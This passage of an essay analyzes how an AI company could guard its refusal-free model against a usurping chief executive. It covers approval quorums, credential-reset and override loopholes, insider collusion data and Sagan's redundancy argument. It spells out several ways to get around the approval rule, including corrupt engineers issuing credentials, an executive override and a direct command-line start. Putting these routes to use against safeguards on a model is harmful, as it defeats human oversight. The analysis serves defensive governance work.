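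A safeguard that only reveals misuse is most useful when someone can still undo the damage. PTI can replace a stolen root key, though slowly, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile or copied model weights.

Strengthening the normal approval process does nothing about the easiest routes in the table. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about blocking a single pathway to an AI catastrophe.

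### A rule for running a model without its refusals

AI companies make versions of their models that lack the usual safeguards. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic, which used a "helpful-only" version of its model Claude Mythos Preview in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology protocols. Such versions are useful for testing, but a usurper could also ask them for help that the ordinary model would refuse.

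The rest of this example is invented. A company requires four of seven keyholders to approve each run of its strongest model with its usual refusals turned off. The company's employees hold four of the seats, and three outside organizations hold one each. If the employees would follow the chief executive, the company can authorize a run by itself, even if all three outside organizations object.

If the company gives one of its seats to a fourth outside organization, the chief executive controls three approvals and needs one outsider. The company could also raise the threshold to five and keep only two seats, giving two to an auditing firm and one each to a university, an insurer and a government institute. The company and the auditing firm, the two largest groups, then hold four seats, so a usurper needs at least three organizations.

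The table compares these arrangements and lists the company's own seats first. The last column assumes that the chief executive is corrupt, that keyholders obey their own organizations, and that each outside organization has an independent 5% chance of being willing to help.

| Rule | Seats held by each organization | Organizations needed | Refusals that block | Chance that the chief executive can get a quorum |
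|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 100% |
| 4 of 7 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 18.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.4% |
| 5 of 7 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.7% |

In each of the last two arrangements, the chief executive needs the help of at least two outside organizations, but the final arrangement is about twice as safe. When he has three seats, he can succeed with any two of the four outside organizations. When he has two seats, as in the final arrangement, he needs either the auditor and one other organization, or all three organizations other than the auditor.

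The higher threshold, however, lets any three keyholders block a legitimate run, and those three can come from as few as two organizations. If each keyholder is independently unavailable 5% of the time, too few will be available for about one in 270 requests, compared with one in 5,200 under the 4-of-7 rule.

The result also depends on the outsiders being independent of the company. If the auditor depends on the company's fees and would do as it asked, the two control four seats and need only one more organization. If the insurer is in the same position, the three control five seats and the count is back to one. The company should therefore check who pays each outside organization as well as who employs each keyholder.

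### Two more ways to start the model

Most companies would want a way to replace a lost credential and a way to act in an emergency. Suppose that in this company two engineers together can reset any keyholder's credential, and two executives together can override the approval rule, for example to have the unrestricted model analyze an attack on the company's network.

Two corrupt engineers could issue themselves five credentials, which lowers the effective count from three to two. If both engineers would follow the head of security, the count falls to one. The override likewise needs two executives, or one if both would do what the chief executive asked.

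If each of the five organizations has a 5% chance of being corruptible, the chance that enough of them are corruptible for the normal approval is about 1 in 2,700. The chance that two particular engineers are both corruptible is 1 in 400 if they are independent. If they would both follow a superior who has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance is 1 in 20. A usurper would therefore have a better chance of succeeding through the engineers than through the seven keyholders, whom the company chose carefully.

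To fix the reset process, the company could make a new credential work only after keyholders from two different outside organizations have confirmed that it belongs to the right person. A chief executive who controls the engineers would then need two outside organizations as well, which restores the count to three. Because any two of the four outside organizations could confirm false credentials, his chance of finding enough help would still be 1.4%, compared with 0.7% if credentials couldn't be reset.

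The confirmation might take a day. Meanwhile, the company would need approvals from five of the remaining six keyholders, and the chance that too few were available would rise from 0.4% to about 3.3%. Requiring the usual five approvals for every reset would be simpler but more dangerous, because the company could never replace the credentials if three keyholders lost theirs together.

The simplest repair for the override is to abolish it. The cost depends on how quickly people answer. Suppose each keyholder takes four hours on average to respond, and that someone who hasn't responded yet is equally likely to do so in any coming hour. The average wait for the fifth approval is then

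4 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 4.4 hours

The fractions come from the number of people still to answer. With seven people left, the first response takes a seventh of the average time, the next takes a sixth, and so on. If two named executives also take four hours each on average, the average wait is 4 × (1/2 + 1), or six hours, because both must answer. The override is faster only if the executives respond faster than the keyholders. If they take 30 minutes on average, the average wait falls to 45 minutes.

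The keyholders could be on call too. If they also responded in 30 minutes on average, five approvals would take about 33 minutes, and the company would have little need for an override. Keyholders would respond more slowly at night and on holidays than this model assumes, so each organization would have to provide deputies. The deputies would not reduce the number of organizations a usurper needs.

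| Repairs | Effective count | Cost in delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, or 1 if staff follow a superior | None |
| Outsiders confirm credential resets | 2, or 1 if executives follow the chief executive | About a day to replace a lost credential |
| The company also abolishes the override | 3 | Urgent approval takes 4.4 hours instead of 45 minutes |
| Keyholders are also on call | 3 | Urgent approval takes about 33 minutes |

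Fixing only the reset doesn't change the count, because the override is still open. The company can still let two executives stop a run at any time.

There are other ways around the rule, so changing it must require the same five approvals, and each outside organization should choose its own keyholders. The computers that run the model must also enforce the rule. Otherwise, an engineer could start the unrestricted version from a command line without approval from any of the seven keyholders.

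### Recruiting people before someone reports it

The benefit of raising the count from two to three depends on how people react when a usurper approaches them. Suppose each person accepts with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise refuses and keeps quiet. After a quiet refusal, the usurper can try the next person.

Silent refusals cost him only time. What matters is whether the next person who does not refuse silently accepts or reports him. The chance of acceptance is a/(a + r), so the chance of getting m acceptances before any report is at most

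P = (a / (a + r))ᵐ

This is an upper limit because a real list of candidates can run out. If a is 10% and r is 30%, the usurper has a 25% chance of recruiting one person before anyone reports him. The chance is 6.3% for two people, 1.6% for three and 0.4% for four. If he needs two acceptances and has only four people to ask, his chance falls from 6.3% to 3.3%.

The formula covers the range between the two extremes described earlier. If everyone who does not accept reports the approach, the formula gives aᵐ, the chance that a recruiter who picks names blindly succeeds. If nobody reports, he can keep asking, and he fails only if the list has too few willing people.

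The next table keeps a at 10% and varies the chance of a report.

| Chance that a person reports the approach | Two recruits | Three recruits | Four recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 30% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 13% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.04% |

Recruiting four people who rarely report is about as easy as recruiting one person from a group in which 30% would report. A company that gives people no safe way to report may therefore gain more from creating one than from adding a fourth approver.

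A report counts towards r only if it reaches someone who acts on it before the usurper succeeds. Bunn and Sagan describe the case of Sharif Mobley, who worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and warned members of his union to look out if a holy war came. The rules required colleagues to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did.

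### How often insiders act together

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* analyzes 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to steal from or cheat their employers. Almost half involved more than one perpetrator.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
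| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

In the survey, groups of three or more were more common than pairs, making up 63% of the frauds with at least two perpetrators. Larger groups should be rare if recruiting were as risky as the 10% and 30% figures imply. If a usurper had a 63% chance of adding each further person before someone reported the scheme, the chance of recruiting three people would be about 25%, and the chance of recruiting four would be about 16%.

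These figures are not estimates of the risk of a coup. Some accomplices were vendors or customers, not colleagues, and some kinds of fraud require a partner. A bribe needs someone to pay it, for example, and 62% of the corruption cases had several perpetrators. The survey also leaves out would-be fraudsters who were reported by the first colleague they approached, before any money was missing, so it makes recruitment look easier than it is. Someone who would split a kickback might still refuse to help a chief executive seize power.

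The data are nevertheless evidence against treating collusion as a remote possibility. Collusion was especially common in a few industries, including technology, where it occurred in 54% of cases.

In *Insider Crime* (1990), Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues studied 62 crimes to help the U.S. Department of Energy anticipate what insiders might do at nuclear weapons facilities. Groups of insiders committed 12 of the crimes (19%). Insiders working with outsiders committed another 32, eight of which involved more than one insider. That makes 20 crimes (32%) with more than one insider. Bunn and Sagan cite this database for their figure of about 10%, which is too low even if only the 12 crimes without outsiders are counted. Hoffman and colleagues selected cases that resembled possible nuclear crimes, so none of these percentages applies to crime in general.

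The formula can underestimate a recruiter because it assumes that he approaches strangers. In the study, the partners in 19 of the 32 crimes with outsiders had known each other before they planned anything, and most were friends or relatives. A person who recruits his friends faces a higher a and a lower r than the average for the staff. In one smuggling ring, airline baggage handlers intimidated coworkers who had learned of the scheme into keeping quiet, which lowered r further. At least five of the 12 groups made up only of insiders were also large, with six or more members.

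A guard at an armored-car company, recently promoted to captain, processed his son's job application under a false name because the son had a criminal record. He then assigned his son to a post from which the two could rob an armored car. A chief executive who chooses the keyholders can appoint accomplices in much the same way, without needing a false name.

The thieves in this study mostly exploited weak security instead of planning elaborately. A Nevada bank barred employees from opening the vault alone but did not enforce the rule, and a supervisor emptied the vault at night. Her boyfriend helped, but she did not need a second employee. ACFE likewise attributes more than half of the frauds in its survey to missing or overridden controls.

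None of the organizations in the 1990 study had security like that of a nuclear weapons facility. But Bunn and Sagan describe a 1998 conspiracy at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities, in which insiders tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Russia's security service said it had foiled the attempt.

### Tips that come too late

Organizations discover fraud most often through tips. Tips exposed 43% of the cases in ACFE's survey, and 55% of the tips came from employees. So employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of those cases, even though many employees must have had reasons to stay silent.

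This quarter cannot stand in for r, because a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. By then the perpetrators had recruited accomplices and taken the money. An employer can still dismiss a thief and recover some of the loss after a year, but an AI company has to hear about a plot before the fifth approval, or at least while it can still stop the run.

Reports may also go to the wrong person. Employees who raised suspicions outside formal channels most often told their direct supervisors, who received 32% of these reports. If the supervisor is part of the plot, the report warns the plotters. Employees may also doubt that reporting an executive will achieve much. Employers fired 75% of ordinary employees caught committing fraud, but only 52% of owners and executives. Of the owners and executives, 12% received no punishment, compared with 2% of ordinary employees.

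Formal reporting channels seem to help. According to ACFE, organizations that had them lost a median of $100,000 and detected fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for organizations without them. Better-run organizations are probably more likely to have such channels, so the channels may not explain the whole difference.

The invented company could give every keyholder and engineer a way to report directly to the outside organizations. It could also automatically notify all seven keyholders of every request, credential reset and change to the rule. A usurper who needed three organizations would then have to worry about the other two before asking anyone for help. The notices would protect the company only if keyholders read them, and they might stop if they got dozens a day.

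### Sagan's warning about adding guards

A company might respond by adding more keyholders. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned against a similar response in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about the rush to hire guards for American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He argued that such efforts can increase the risk they are meant to reduce, and gave three reasons.

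Engineers call the first a common-mode error, a fault in one component that disables the whole system. An extra engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to be destroyed by an engine fire. Similarly, an extra guard could be working for the attackers. Hoffman and colleagues found that guards were responsible for 41% of the crimes against guarded targets in their database.

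The second reason is the social shirking described earlier. The third is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because the added protection makes them feel safe.

When Ghaffarzadegan simulated these effects, common-mode errors meant that hiring more guards eventually reduced security. In the simulation, managers hired guards whenever security seemed too low. The number of infiltrators depended on the size of the force and on the chance of infiltration, which rose as the force outgrew the organization's ability to supervise it. Security improved at first but began to fall before it reached the managers' target, so they hired still more guards, which lowered it further. Social shirking worsened the decline. Overcompensation did not cause the decline but left the system more vulnerable to an infiltrator.

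The decline depends heavily on the assumption that the ability to supervise guards stays fixed while the force grows. An organization that hired supervisors and investigators along with the guards might avoid the decline.

Bunn replied that Sagan had shown why managers should think carefully about the number of guards, but not that adding guards would make a particular site less safe, which Sagan does not claim. Bunn pointed out that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers can be disastrous, but one among 20 would make little difference. He added that guards who expect to lose may run away, so a larger force can make each guard more effective. He accepted that hurried hiring brings problems such as tired guards, shorter training and weaker background checks.

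### What the argument means for approvers

One corrupt guard may be able to let attackers in, but a run that needs five approvals can't be authorized by one corrupt approver. Sagan's first reason therefore matters less for approvers, as long as the threshold rises with the number of keyholders, but social shirking is a bigger problem.

The models that Bunn compared for guards can show how much this might matter. Suppose that an approver working alone has a 75% chance of catching a bad request, the same as a lone guard in those models, and that one objection is enough to stop it. The table shows the chance that the request gets past everyone if each additional approver makes all of them less careful.

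| Approvers | Each addition subtracts 15 percentage points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 8.3% |
| 3 | 17% | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 24% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 44% | 8.3% | 0.9% |

A second approver helps under all three assumptions. Whether more than two help depends on how strong the shirking is. Five approvers are worse than one in the first column but much better in the last. Bunn argued that the first model is implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently do not find these forces useless.

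A company can reduce shirking by hiding each keyholder's decision until all have voted, and by requiring each to write down a reason. It could also let a single objection pause a run until the other keyholders have read it. That would let each keyholder delay a run but not veto it permanently.

Bunn suggested using mock attacks on nuclear sites to measure how the size of a guard force affects its performance. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to look seriously for evidence that they shirk. An AI company could likewise vary the number of approvers in the tests described earlier, with flawed proposals and improper requests. Recording who objected, who went along and who reported the request would measure shirking and help replace the guesses for a and r.

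Such tests are useful only if nobody being tested knows about them in advance. At the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee, managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings a mock attack would target and how many attackers would take part. According to Bunn and Sagan, the guard force earned scores of "outstanding" and $2.2 million in bonuses before government inspectors exposed the cheating in 2004.
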